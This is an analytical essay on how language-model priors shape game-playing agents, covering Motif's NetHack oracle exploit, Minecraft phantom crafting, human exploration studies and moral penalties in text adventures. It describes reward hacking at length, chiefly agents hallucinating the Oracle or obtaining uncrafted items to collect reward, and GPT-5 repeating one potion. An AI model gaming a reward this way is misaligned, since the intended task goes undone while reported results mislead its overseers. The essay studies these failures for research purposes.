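The lower rate makes sense, because reaching the real Oracle is harder than eating a mold near the surface. More importantly, the result shows that Motif's agents could do the task as its designers intended. When the software also rewarded finding a hallucinated Oracle, agents trained with the default prompt settled on that easier method.

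Motif-only agents did slightly better than the baselines on oracle-sober, according to the paper. This is slightly inconsistent with D'Oro's statement that these agents never find the Oracle in the original task. They may have found it so rarely that D'Oro simply said "never".

The researchers suggest that a better prompt could raise the success rate. The Oracle appears in only one of the two branches that lead down from the early dungeon, so a prompt that favored that branch would save the agent a lot of exploration.

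The new rule blocks only the one trick that the researchers had seen, so "un-hackable", the paper's term for this version, is too strong. They had not expected hallucination, and a better player might find another trick.

### Is the combination to blame?

The Motif team named the phenomenon misalignment by composition. They define it as misaligned behavior that emerges when an agent optimizes the sum of two rewards, even though optimizing either one alone leads to aligned behavior. D'Oro finds this surprising, since one might expect the sum of two harmless rewards to be harmless too.

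The task's reward may have been faulty from the start, and the weaker agents may never have got far enough to encounter the fault. The agent that trained on this reward alone learned nothing, and D'Oro himself describes its aligned behavior as "incompetent". An agent that never collects a reward can't exploit it, so this agent's behavior doesn't show that the reward was harmless.

A small example shows the difference. All the numbers in this table are invented, apart from the 500 for a success and the 30% success rate for hallucination. They give the average reward per game, with the weights already applied and without discounting later rewards:

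| Way of playing | Task's reward | Motif's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless play and an early death | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful play near the surface | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Going down to the real Oracle, with 5% success | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| Hallucinating the Oracle, with 30% success | 150 | 4 | 154 |

The task's reward already ranks hallucination first, without any help from Motif. Adding Motif's reward changes the totals slightly but leaves hallucination on top.

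The agent with only the task's reward may have failed to learn the trick because it played too carelessly to stumble on it. Suppose that a game lasts 2,000 steps, so two billion steps of training amount to a million games. Suppose also that a careless player completes the whole trick by accident once in 100 million games and a careful player once in 10,000. Over all of training, the careless agent can expect 0.01 accidental successes, so it almost certainly never sees the reward, while the careful agent can expect about 100, which may be enough to learn from. The careless agent also can't learn to be careful, because the task's reward is zero until its first success, however well it plays.

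Genuine misalignment by composition would be different, because the problem would come from adding the rewards and not from a fault in either one that a better player could uncover. For example, again with invented numbers, one harmless behavior might earn 10 from the first reward and nothing from the second, while another harmless behavior earns the reverse and a harmful behavior earns 7 from each. An agent trained on either reward alone will choose a harmless behavior, no matter how skilled it is. An agent trained on the sum will choose the harmful one, because it earns 14 instead of 10.

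The oracle case looks much more like the table than like this second example. Oracle-sober is good evidence for this, because Klissarov and colleagues changed only the condition for success. The agent still trained on a sum of two rewards, and it could solve the task as intended.

The reworded prompt complicates this reading, because it removed the trick but left the faulty check in place, so the fault alone didn't determine what the agent would do. Motif's reward made the agent good enough to reach the fault and also influenced whether it did. D'Oro gives a similar explanation, which is more convincing than the name his team chose for it. He writes that the abilities an agent gains from Motif's reward give it "more surface area" to exploit the task's reward.

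To separate the two accounts, researchers could take a trained Motif-only agent, switch off Motif's reward and continue training it on the task's reward alone. If the agent then learned to hallucinate the Oracle, skill plus a faulty reward would be enough to explain the behavior, without the sum of the two rewards. If it didn't, the result would be less conclusive, because the agent might have forgotten how to survive before its first success.

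Which account is right affects how rewards would be tested. If composition is the concern, testers would try rewards in combination as well as one at a time. Concern about hidden faults is a reason to also test each reward with the strongest agent available, since a reward can look safe only because the agent is too weak to misuse it. D'Oro suspects that similar problems could arise in training chat assistants, where developers often combine several rewards that may conflict. The oracle case is weak evidence for this possibility because its two rewards hardly needed to interact.

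### Did Llama 2's taste for corpses help?

Besides keeping the agent alive, Motif's reward may have encouraged it to eat corpses. Under the default prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring messages include "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" and a similar question about a partly eaten rothe, another monster in the game. The model probably also scores the same question about a yellow mold highly, and the first corpse of each kind earns the full reward.

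An agent with this reward has a reason to try eating whatever it kills. Sooner or later it would eat a yellow mold and start hallucinating, and an Oracle might then appear next to it by chance. This is conjecture, since Klissarov and colleagues did not test it. The agent also needs to eat to avoid starving.

The rule that shrinks the reward for repeated messages could also have contributed. A hallucinating hero sees random names in messages as well as random symbols on the map, so a fight with a single jackal can produce several messages that the agent has not seen before in that game. Their novelty would make hallucination mildly rewarding even without the Oracle. But D'Oro reports that Motif-only agents behaved as usual, which suggests that any such effect was weak.

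One of the least preferred messages is "Everything looks SO boring now.", which NetHack prints when a hallucination wears off. The message comes from the recorded games, so at least one of the score-trained agents that made them had hallucinated, even without Motif. But those agents got no reward for seeing the Oracle, so they had no reason to stay next to a monster and keep pressing Enter.

To test whether Llama 2's preference for messages about eating corpses helped the combined agent learn the trick, researchers could set the reward for all such messages to zero and train the agent again. If it still learned the trick about as often, the preference would not have mattered much.

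### Phantom tools in Minecraft

*AI Finds A Way* describes a case in which a prior drawn from how people play was not a sufficient safeguard, though it might seem a better one than a language model's evaluation of game messages. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, a building and survival game, with a method called Video PreTraining (VPT). The agents saw the same screen as a human player and used a keyboard and mouse.

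The researchers recorded a small set of games with the players' key presses and mouse movements. From these, a program learned to infer which action led from one video frame to the next. It then labeled a huge collection of online Minecraft videos with its best guesses, and an agent learned to imitate the players in them. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent further by rewarding it for obtaining useful items.

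This gave the agent human habits that it didn't have to learn from rewards. For example, people usually keep tools they will need later. Such habits often helped, because making advanced items in Minecraft takes a long sequence of steps.

They did not stop the agent from exploiting a glitch. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player never crafted it. The player can't use the item and hasn't spent any materials on it, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

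The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. Without a real table it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, one of the simplest tools in the game, which it needed to move on to better materials. The researchers thought this was the main reason reinforcement learning failed when it started directly from the general VPT model.

A second version of the agent avoided the problem. The researchers had given it extra training on the first few minutes of human games, when players nearly always make a crafting table and simple tools. They suspected that it had a stronger habit of crafting properly, which made it less likely to be misled by the glitch. Once it could make real tools, it earned much more reward by using them than it could from phantom items.

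The two exploits differ in how much reward they bring over a whole game. In Minecraft, phantom crafting earns a little reward at once but blocks the agent from larger rewards later, so an agent that learns to play well has a reason to give it up. In NetHack, greater skill makes it possible for the agent to hallucinate the Oracle, and doing so earns the full reward for the task, so the agent has nothing better to learn.

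The human prior also worked differently in each case. VPT's prior directly shaped the agent's actions, so training on the right part of human play could make the agent likely to try proper crafting first. Motif's prior only made some messages more rewarding than others. A person who read the oracle task's description would know that a hallucinated Oracle doesn't count, but Motif's reward gave the agent no way to learn this.

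### Do priors make exploits worse?

*AI Finds A Way* argues that models trained on huge amounts of human data don't end such failures and can even "supercharge" them. It reports that earlier algorithms had not found the trick in the oracle case. The Motif researchers speculated that their reward made the search more powerful, so the agent reached rarer parts of the game.

The oracle case supports a modest version of this argument. Motif's reward helped the agent survive for thousands of steps, and the agent could not have used the trick without that ability. The argument also fits Klissarov and colleagues' finding that agents succeeded more consistently on this task with the largest Llama 2. Because the successful agents under the default prompt were hallucinating, a better judge seems to have made the cheating more reliable.

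The Minecraft case supports the argument less well. The general VPT model did not prevent an exploit, but the version with extra training on early play did. A prior can evidently protect against a loophole if it makes the intended behavior easy enough to find.

Agents without such a prior also exploit rewards, as other anecdotes in the same collection show. A boat-racing agent trained on its game's score circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. An agent rewarded for new screens in Pokémon Red stayed near animated water and flowers, because the animation kept producing screens that counted as new. Those exploits needed far less skill than surviving in NetHack until a yellow mold turns up. Since Dharna and colleagues chose cases because they were surprising, we can't tell from the collection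 whether priors make exploits more common.

The oracle trick may not require a language model. Zheng and colleagues knew that agents could cheat at the oracle task but kept it because it is still hard and its reward is very rare. They report how often their agents succeeded, including those with a reward based on word vectors, but not whether the hero was hallucinating at the time. If the word-vector agents also ate yellow molds and pressed Enter, any reward that keeps an agent alive and active for long enough might lead to the same trick.

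## Do agents guided by language models explore as people do in other games?

Priors are hard to study in NetHack because researchers can't take away what a player already knows about doors and daggers. In a small game they build themselves, researchers can change how the game looks without changing its rules. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* to measure how much people depend on familiar cues.

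In one experiment, forty people played a simple platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess. They finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played the same game with new textures that hid what everything was, and they needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A curiosity-driven learning agent took about four million inputs in either version, because it had no expectations about the objects for the new textures to disrupt.

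The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink blob. A different group of 120 people played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

| What the players faced | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
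| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Filled space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

The 20-minute average is probably too low, because many people quit that version before finishing it and the researchers had to raise the pay.

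Knowing what specific objects do clearly helped people. In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 people did so when both were plain blocks. Hiding the blocks among decoys hurt performance even more. Dubey and colleagues conclude that knowing what a key is for matters less than the general expectations that distinct objects are worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike.

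Motif's language model mainly contributes specific knowledge, such as what doors are used for. NetHack's messages may provide some general knowledge, because they make events stand out, as a bright color makes a block stand out from a wall. However, the agent rewarded for every message played poorly.

Redrawing a game could also just make the screen harder to read. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained the curiosity-driven agent on redrawn versions of the small game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the platforms made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its type of neural network, which treats similar patches of an image similarly. These averages cover only successful training runs, but they suggest that people struggled mostly because they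 could no longer use their priors.

Priors can also make exploration worse. Another game had rewards hidden in empty space and a princess in plain view. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. An agent that explored exactly as people do would also have missed the hidden rewards.

### Three jobs for a language model

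Language models are trained on a great deal of text about keys, doors and princesses. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *SENSEI* that, since people wrote most of that text, a model's answers probably reflect what people find interesting. Two systems from 2023, ELLM and OMNI, rest on the same assumption. Zheng and colleagues derived their word-vector baseline from ELLM, and OMNI uses a language model to choose training tasks that are interesting as well as learnable.

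The language model's job differs between systems. In Motif it judges past events. In ELLM and OMNI it proposes or selects goals. In other systems it chooses moves or ready-made skills. A model could do one of these jobs much as a person would and another quite differently. In NetHack, for example, agents trained on Llama 2's judgments played well, but an agent whose moves Llama 2 chose made no progress.

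### A judge that looks at pictures

SENSEI extends Motif's idea to games and simulations without text messages. An agent first explores with Plan2Explore, an older method that seeks out situations whose outcome the agent can't yet predict. GPT-4 then picks the more interesting image from each of a set of pairs collected during this exploration. As in Motif, a reward model learns from these choices.

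The agent also learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. This network learns to predict how interesting a situation will be, so the agent can evaluate situations it has only imagined. A simplified form of its reward is:

$$r = r_{\text{sem}} + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the predicted interestingness, and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is how much several small networks disagree when each predicts the next state. The weight *β* is low until $r_{\text{sem}}$ passes a threshold, then rises. The agent therefore first heads for something interesting, such as a key, and then tries actions whose results it can't yet predict, such as picking the key up.

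Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI on two tasks in MiniHack, a set of small challenges built from NetHack. The agent has to fetch a key to unlock a room in one task and to open a chest in the other. SENSEI completed both tasks more often than Plan2Explore, although neither agent received any reward for doing so. With a simulated robot arm at a desk, SENSEI handled most of the objects more often than Plan2Explore, which mostly stretched the arm. The robot results come from only three training runs per method. SENSEI did about as well when GPT-4 wrote the description of the desk as when a person did.

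The researchers also removed the disagreement term, so that only GPT-4's preferences guided the agent. The agent often carried the key to the chest, then stayed there without opening it. Standing at the chest with the key counted as interesting, and opening the chest would have ended the game.

A person who had carried a key that far would surely try it on the chest. GPT-4 probably rated the scene highly because the chest was about to open, but the agent received the rating without the reason. Motif's agents failed in a similar way without the rule that reduces the reward for repeats. In both systems, something other than the language model has to make the agent move on.

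### How people explore without a goal

The SENSEI experiments compare agents only with other agents. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline from recordings of people playing Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. The analysis covered 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older, who played for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did but were given no goal and saw no score.

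The researchers measured play in three ways, each of which others had proposed as an explanation of curiosity. Entropy measures how varied a player's situations are:

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)$$

Here *p*(*s*) is the share of the player's experience spent in situation *s*. Entropy is zero for a player who stays in one situation and highest for a player who divides their time evenly among many.

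Information gain measures how new the player's actions are. After a player has tried an action *N* times in a given situation, their total information about it is log(1 + *N*), so the first attempt adds about 0.69 and the tenth adds less than 0.10. The researchers averaged these gains over all the actions in a game.

Empowerment measures how much control a player has:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

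*I* is mutual information, here how much knowing the action *A* reduces uncertainty about the next situation *S′*. Empowerment is 2 bits if four actions reliably lead to four different results, and zero if all four do nothing. A player's total empowerment is the sum over all situations, calculated from what the player has tried.

People who unlocked more achievements, such as making a tool, had higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain was not linked to achievements, perhaps because a player can gain plenty of information by trying useless actions everywhere. Entropy rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety (entropy) may be the better guide early in exploration and control (empowerment) later.

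Part of this result may follow from the definitions. The researchers defined a situation partly by what the player was carrying, so a player who collects wood, then stone, then a pickaxe automatically enters new situations. Achievements would then raise entropy even if no player cared about variety. But empowerment has independent support. Lidayan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Franziska Brändle and colleagues in which people playing Little Alchemy, a game about combining elements into new ones, seemed to prefer actions that would give them more options later.

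For comparison, Lidayan and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on intrinsic reward, one for novelty and one for entropy. Adults explored better than both on every measure. The agent rewarded for entropy had less entropy than the other trained agents, though its reward measured entropy differently. A third kind of agent, rewarded for achievements and staying healthy, matched the adults in achievements per game. The agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to perform about as well.

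People brought priors to the game that the agents lacked, since 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft. None of the agents used a language model, so the study can't show whether one would have closed the gap. ELLM has also been tested in Crafter, and Lidayan and colleagues have released their recordings, so someone could train ELLM's agents on the same slightly simplified version of the game and compare them with the human players on all three measures.

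Language may have helped some of the human players. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyze, those who more often put a goal into words, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and confident players might talk more about their plans.

### Which potion to make next

ELLM and OMNI rely on a language model to choose goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' goal choices with people's. It used data from 175 people who had played an alchemy game with six potions. Each potion had one hidden recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients, and some recipes contained clues to others.

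After 12 practice trials, the players had 144 trials in which they chose a potion and guessed its recipe. They then took a surprise test in which they had to make every potion. Nobody had told them to learn the recipes, and they earned nothing extra for doing so.

Five language models played a text version 50 times each, with the full history of their earlier attempts in the prompt. Other researchers had trained one of them, Centaur, on psychology experiments to imitate people.

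| Average over players or runs | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes in the test | Chose the same potion again | Entropy of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

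People came close to choosing all six potions equally often, which would give a choice entropy of 1.79. They worked out one recipe after another and often went back through the ones they knew.

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and repeated it. Its median test score was 17%, about what a player would get by knowing one potion in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the first potion on the list most often in every run, and usually kept failing to make it. A two-ingredient potion has only 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion has 24, so trying each one once would have been enough to find the right recipe.

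Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's repetition as reward hacking, but the term seems too strong. The prompt introduced a game about creating potions, and repeating a known recipe creates one every time. People who have signed up for a psychology study may assume that the researchers want to see more than repetition.

The researchers tested something close to this explanation by telling three of the models that they were university students in a study for course credit. GPT-5 still chose the same potion again 95% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step raised its success during free choice to 99%, but made it even more repetitive. So a misunderstanding about the purpose of the game doesn't seem to explain much.

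Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It learned nearly every recipe, and it repeated potions and chose easy ones at rates that did not differ significantly from people's. But it rarely tested recipes in the order in which the ingredients were listed, as many people did, perhaps so they wouldn't have to remember each failure. Step-by-step reasoning and the student persona both made it switch potions more often than people do. When all the measures were combined, each model's runs were farther from the nearest person than people were from each other.

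The differences also depend on the task. In a second game, players filled fishing nets and had to decide when to give up on a half-full one. People tend to persist too long, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B did so to a similar degree. GPT-5 persisted even longer, and Centaur gave up too soon. The human data for this game were public, so some of the models may have seen them in training.

The newest model that Molinaro and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4, played the original game through a web browser, as people had. It tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, might choose differently.

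Two related studies reach similar conclusions. *Mind the Gap: The Divergence Between Human and LLM-Generated Tasks* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that people and GPT-4o came up with on request and found that they differed. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studied language models in Little Alchemy and reached the conclusion in its title.

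This counts against the assumption behind ELLM and OMNI, but it is less relevant to Motif. A model that keeps making the same potion might still judge a new potion more interesting if asked to compare the two. Motif uses the model only for such comparisons, and its rule for repeats would soon remove the reward for making the same potion.

### Thirty hours on an island

How a model chooses goals also depends on the system around it, including the notes it keeps. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small model, Qwen3-4B, invent its own tasks on a computer. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a prime-number checker and several programs for checking square numbers, all common exercises in training data. When it failed to record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same one again, and better notes made its tasks more varied.

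In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger model a body on a simulated island. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours there without a task. They stacked blocks into towers, bowled with a rock, tested how far they could throw things and drew constellations on the ground. One agent made a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time to avoid repeating a shape.

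The agents also learned from this. Afterward, eight of the 13 could build more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of 13 newcomers. Six of them discovered that a block flies much higher if the thrower jumps first, which the designers of the island hadn't known.

Such variety looks far more human than making one potion 140 times. The difference can't be due entirely to the model, because Cloos and colleagues also ran agents with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that got stuck on the first potion in the list. Those agents showed the same signs of play, though less strongly than those with Opus 4.7. The island offered much more to do, the agents kept notes, and a file described them as curious and easily bored. With so many differences, we can't tell from the two studies which one mattered.

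The island study also cannot show whether the agents played as people would, because it compared Claude models with each other and included no human players. A language model scored the transcripts for signs of play, such as made-up rules and make-believe, using examples of ordinary human play as a guide.

### Opponents that seem human

People did judge the agents in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), a study from the game company Electronic Arts and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The researchers built a shooting game in which two teams of two fight to hold a zone. On one team, the language model Gemma 3 27B chose a skill for each agent about twice a second: go to the zone, fight, defend the zone or retreat. Separate networks, trained by reinforcement learning, carried out the skills.

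Fifteen people played against this team and two others. One followed hand-written rules for choosing among the same kinds of behavior, and the other used a single network that had learned the whole game. Afterward, each person picked the opponents that seemed most humanlike.

| Team | Chosen as most humanlike | Wins against people | Shots that hit, in matches between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned by the language model | 9 of 15 | 25.6% | 32% |
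| Single trained network | 5 of 15 | 1.1% | 56% |
| Hand-written rules | 1 of 15 | 13.3% | 96% |

Players said that the winning team adapted to them, did several things at once and fetched health packs when it was hurt. But no team looked very human. The team planned by the language model averaged 2.8 on a five-point scale of human-likeness, just below neutral.

The vote shows that few people found the rule-based team humanlike, but the 9-to-5 split between the other two teams is weak evidence that one was more convincing. If they were equally convincing, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 42% of the time.

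The language model may not be the only reason its team seemed human, either. The worse a team's aim was, the more human it seemed to voters, and the team that almost never missed seemed the least human. Perhaps people expect other people to miss. A control team with the same poor aim that switched skills at random would show how much the model's planning added.

This result doesn't contradict the potion experiment, because the two studies measure different kinds of human-likeness. Hösch and colleagues asked whether opponents seemed human to the people playing against them, while Molinaro and colleagues compared statistics of behavior. Gemma also chose from only four skills in a game with a fixed aim, so it never had to decide what was worth doing.

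### Models that play NetHack and unfamiliar games

By late 2026, language models playing NetHack themselves were getting much further than the ones that had judged messages for Motif. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with BALROG's progress score, the scale built from human wins. GPT-6 Astra's best game on the BALROG leaderboard reached 20.6%, in a basic setup that shows the model only its last 16 observations.

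PRO-LONG gives a model a log of everything it has seen and done, which it can search by writing code. With this log, GPT-5.6's best first game reached 25.7%. When the model played five games in a row and kept the log, its best result was 40.8%. On average, the best of five games reached 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. All five games used the same random seed, so the agent may have been able to recognize parts of the dungeon, which ordinary players can't do.

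The progress score doesn't measure style, and the details of the setup can change a model's play drastically. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games when it could call ready-made skills, and in 3% when it had to choose single commands. It entered the Gnomish Mines in 47% of games with the skills and 3% with single commands. Comparing GPT-5's style with people's would therefore give very different results in the two setups. With the ready-made skills, some of the style would come from the programmers who wrote procedures such as "explore" and "emergency escape".

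NetHack is also familiar to these models from text. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games with undisclosed rules, is closer to the situation of Dubey and colleagues' players, who had to work out what the blocks on the screen did. For each level, the score compares the number of actions an agent takes, *a*, with a baseline from human players, *h*:

$$S = \min\{(h/a)^2,\ 1.15\}$$

An agent scores 25% on a level if it needs twice as many actions as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, using PRO-LONG, averaged 94.6% on the public games with a limit of 2,000 actions per game. It therefore explored about as efficiently as people, at least as measured by number of moves.

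The agents' methods were not very human. In one game, Fable 5 wrote its own simulation of the rules, replayed its recorded actions through it and compared the predicted screens with the real ones. In another, GPT-5.5 had to steer two blocks through a maze at once, so it wrote a program that searched for routes of more than 50 moves. The score counts only moves made in the game itself, not simulated ones.

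## Do a language model's moral judgments change what game agents do?

Priors about keys, doors and ladders are practical common sense, or knowledge of what is likely to work. Moral common sense is the knowledge that some actions, such as robbing a harmless stranger, are wrong even when they work. A player can have one without the other, for example by knowing that doors lead somewhere but not that robbery is wrong.

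NetHack is a poor test of moral common sense. Most creatures the hero kills are trying to kill the hero, so a kind player and a cruel one would usually make the same move. The game penalizes a few acts, such as killing a pet, but it doesn't label harm more broadly. The evidence from Motif is therefore almost entirely about the pet, which the agent may have spared because it had lost an incentive to kill it. The prompt used for the Monster Slayer agent also made attacking a dog more attractive.

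*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) makes a similar criticism of moral gridworlds, simple maps on which entering certain squares does harm. Such maps can only test crude moral choices, such as whether to step on babies. The article recommends text games because language can describe much subtler situations.

### A conscience for text adventures

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a moral test from 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s, including *Zork I*. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally significant event. The software can therefore report harm no matter how the agent causes it.

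Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, theft or killing an animal as 2, and trespassing or lying as 1. An agent's immorality score is the sum of these ratings for everything bad it does to others in an episode. The games' own points are a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs were immoral by these labels.

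Their main method uses the labels only for scoring. A small language model, GPT-2, proposes commands, and the agent learns an estimate *Q* of how much future reward each would bring. Another language model, RoBERTa, has learned from examples of everyday right and wrong. It reads each command as a short sentence beginning with "I" and gives it an immorality score *f*. The agent then chooses using adjusted values:

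$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

Here *c* is the text on the screen and *a* is the command. The last term is 1 if the immorality score exceeds the threshold *τ* and 0 otherwise. A penalty of 10 practically bans a flagged command. It applies from the start of training, so the agent doesn't have to commit murder to learn to avoid it.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried the same penalty with different sources of moral judgment:

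| Source of the judgments | Immorality per episode | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Model trained to predict how pleasant a situation is | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Model trained on everyday morality | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| The games' own moral labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| *Expert human walkthrough, for comparison* | 14.12 | 100% |

The morality model reduced immorality by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its averages.) Just over half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Without them, immorality would have fallen by about 25%.

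Better judgments led to less harm, which is good evidence that the content of the judgments matters. But the pleasantness model still reduced immorality by 22%, even though it was hardly better than chance at telling immoral commands from others. Perhaps banning some of an agent's commands prevents some harm regardless of which ones are banned. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report results for an agent with randomly chosen bans, which would have shown how much harm is prevented this way.

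The morality model lowered scores very little, but these agents scored few points to begin with. *Persona Dynamics* (2025), which used a personality classifier to steer agents through the same games, reports that in 10 of the 25 games no type of agent scored in more than a tenth of attempts. Winning every point apparently requires considerable harm, since even the expert walkthroughs have an immorality score of 14.12. A more capable agent might therefore have to give up more points to behave well. But the experts did far less harm for each percentage point of progress (0.14, compared with 0.52 for the agent with the morality model), so the agents did a lot of harm that didn't help them progress.

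Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied moral judgments earlier, when training the model that proposes commands. They used Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, to rate the training examples. An example that Delphi rated 90% likely to be bad counted a tenth as much as a harmless one, so the model seldom learned to propose commands like it.

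Ammanabrolu and colleagues' agent, GALAD, did 15% less harm than Hendrycks and colleagues' agent and won slightly more points. (The 25% in the abstract refers to harm per unit of progress.) The 15% may understate the effect of Delphi's moral judgments, because GALAD also learned from extra game transcripts. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues gave the older agent the same transcripts, it became more harmful, and GALAD did 42% less harm than that version. They also trained an agent with Delphi's preferences reversed. It did more harm than GALAD and won fewer points, so behaving badly doesn't always earn more points in these games.

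### Penalizing an action or withholding a reward

Jiminy Cricket penalizes its agent for choosing an action that the language model rates poorly, while Motif only withholds reward for an event rated poorly. Suppose an agent can get past a guard by killing him, which earns 5 points, or by waiting for him to leave, which earns 3. Suppose also that Motif's reward is 1.2 for the message that the guard has left and zero for the message that he is dead. These numbers are invented, but the penalties in the table are those Hendrycks and colleagues used.

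The last column applies the Jiminy Cricket agent's choice rule to all the schemes so that they can be compared. Under this rule, the agent picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. Motif's agents use a different learning algorithm, and the example ignores everything that happens after the guard is gone.

| Scheme | Value of killing | Value of waiting | Chance of killing |
|---|---|---|---|
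| Game points only | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Penalty of 10 on the choice | 5 − 10 = −5 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Penalty of 0.5 in the reward | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 3 | 82% |
| Game points plus Motif's reward | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 | 69% |
| Motif's reward only | 0 | 1.2 | 23% |

Withholding a reward doesn't remove the 5 points that the game itself gives for killing the guard. It can make the alternative more attractive, but only if the alternative produces a message that Llama 2 rates highly. If waiting produced no such message, the Motif-only agent would be indifferent and kill the guard half the time. Even with the large penalty, an agent would still prefer killing if it were worth more than 13 points.

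The small penalty corresponds to another method that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, which subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward after each immoral action. With RoBERTa's judgments, this reduced immorality to 2.15, not quite as far as the penalty on choices. The gap was much wider with the games' own labels, at 1.26 for the reward deduction and 0.13 for the penalty on choices. A larger deduction might have narrowed it. One advantage of changing the reward is that the software can judge an action after seeing its effects.

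Klissarov and colleagues could in principle make Motif penalize events with low values by dropping the median rule and letting those values stay negative. But under the rule for repeats, the penalty for kicking a kitten a second time would be only an eighth of the first, and the penalty for the tenth kick would be almost nothing, so penalties for harm would have to be exempt from that rule. Llama 2 would also need a prompt about right and wrong instead of progress.

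### Stories with a choice of actions

An agent in a text adventure can fail just because it doesn't find the right command. MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, avoids this by using 134 interactive stories in which the player picks from a list. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes its labels for more than 572,000 scenes. The labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, stealing and killing, as well as harm to other characters' well-being and how much power the agent gains, for example through money or social influence.

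Pan and colleagues gave reward-trained agents an "artificial conscience", which lowers the value of a choice during training if a language model predicts that it is harmful. They also tested language-model agents with and without a moral instruction in the prompt. Mujtaba and colleagues repeated these comparisons on ten of the stories, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in place of GPT-4. They set the harm scores so that an agent choosing at random gets 100:

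| Agent | Share of points won | Ethical violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on game points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained on game points, with the conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8% | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 with a moral prompt | 12.4% | 97 | 99 |

The conscience reduced the agent's violations by 35% and its points by 7%. This is stronger evidence than Jiminy Cricket's because the agent wins nearly 30% of the points, which is enough for a drop in performance to show.

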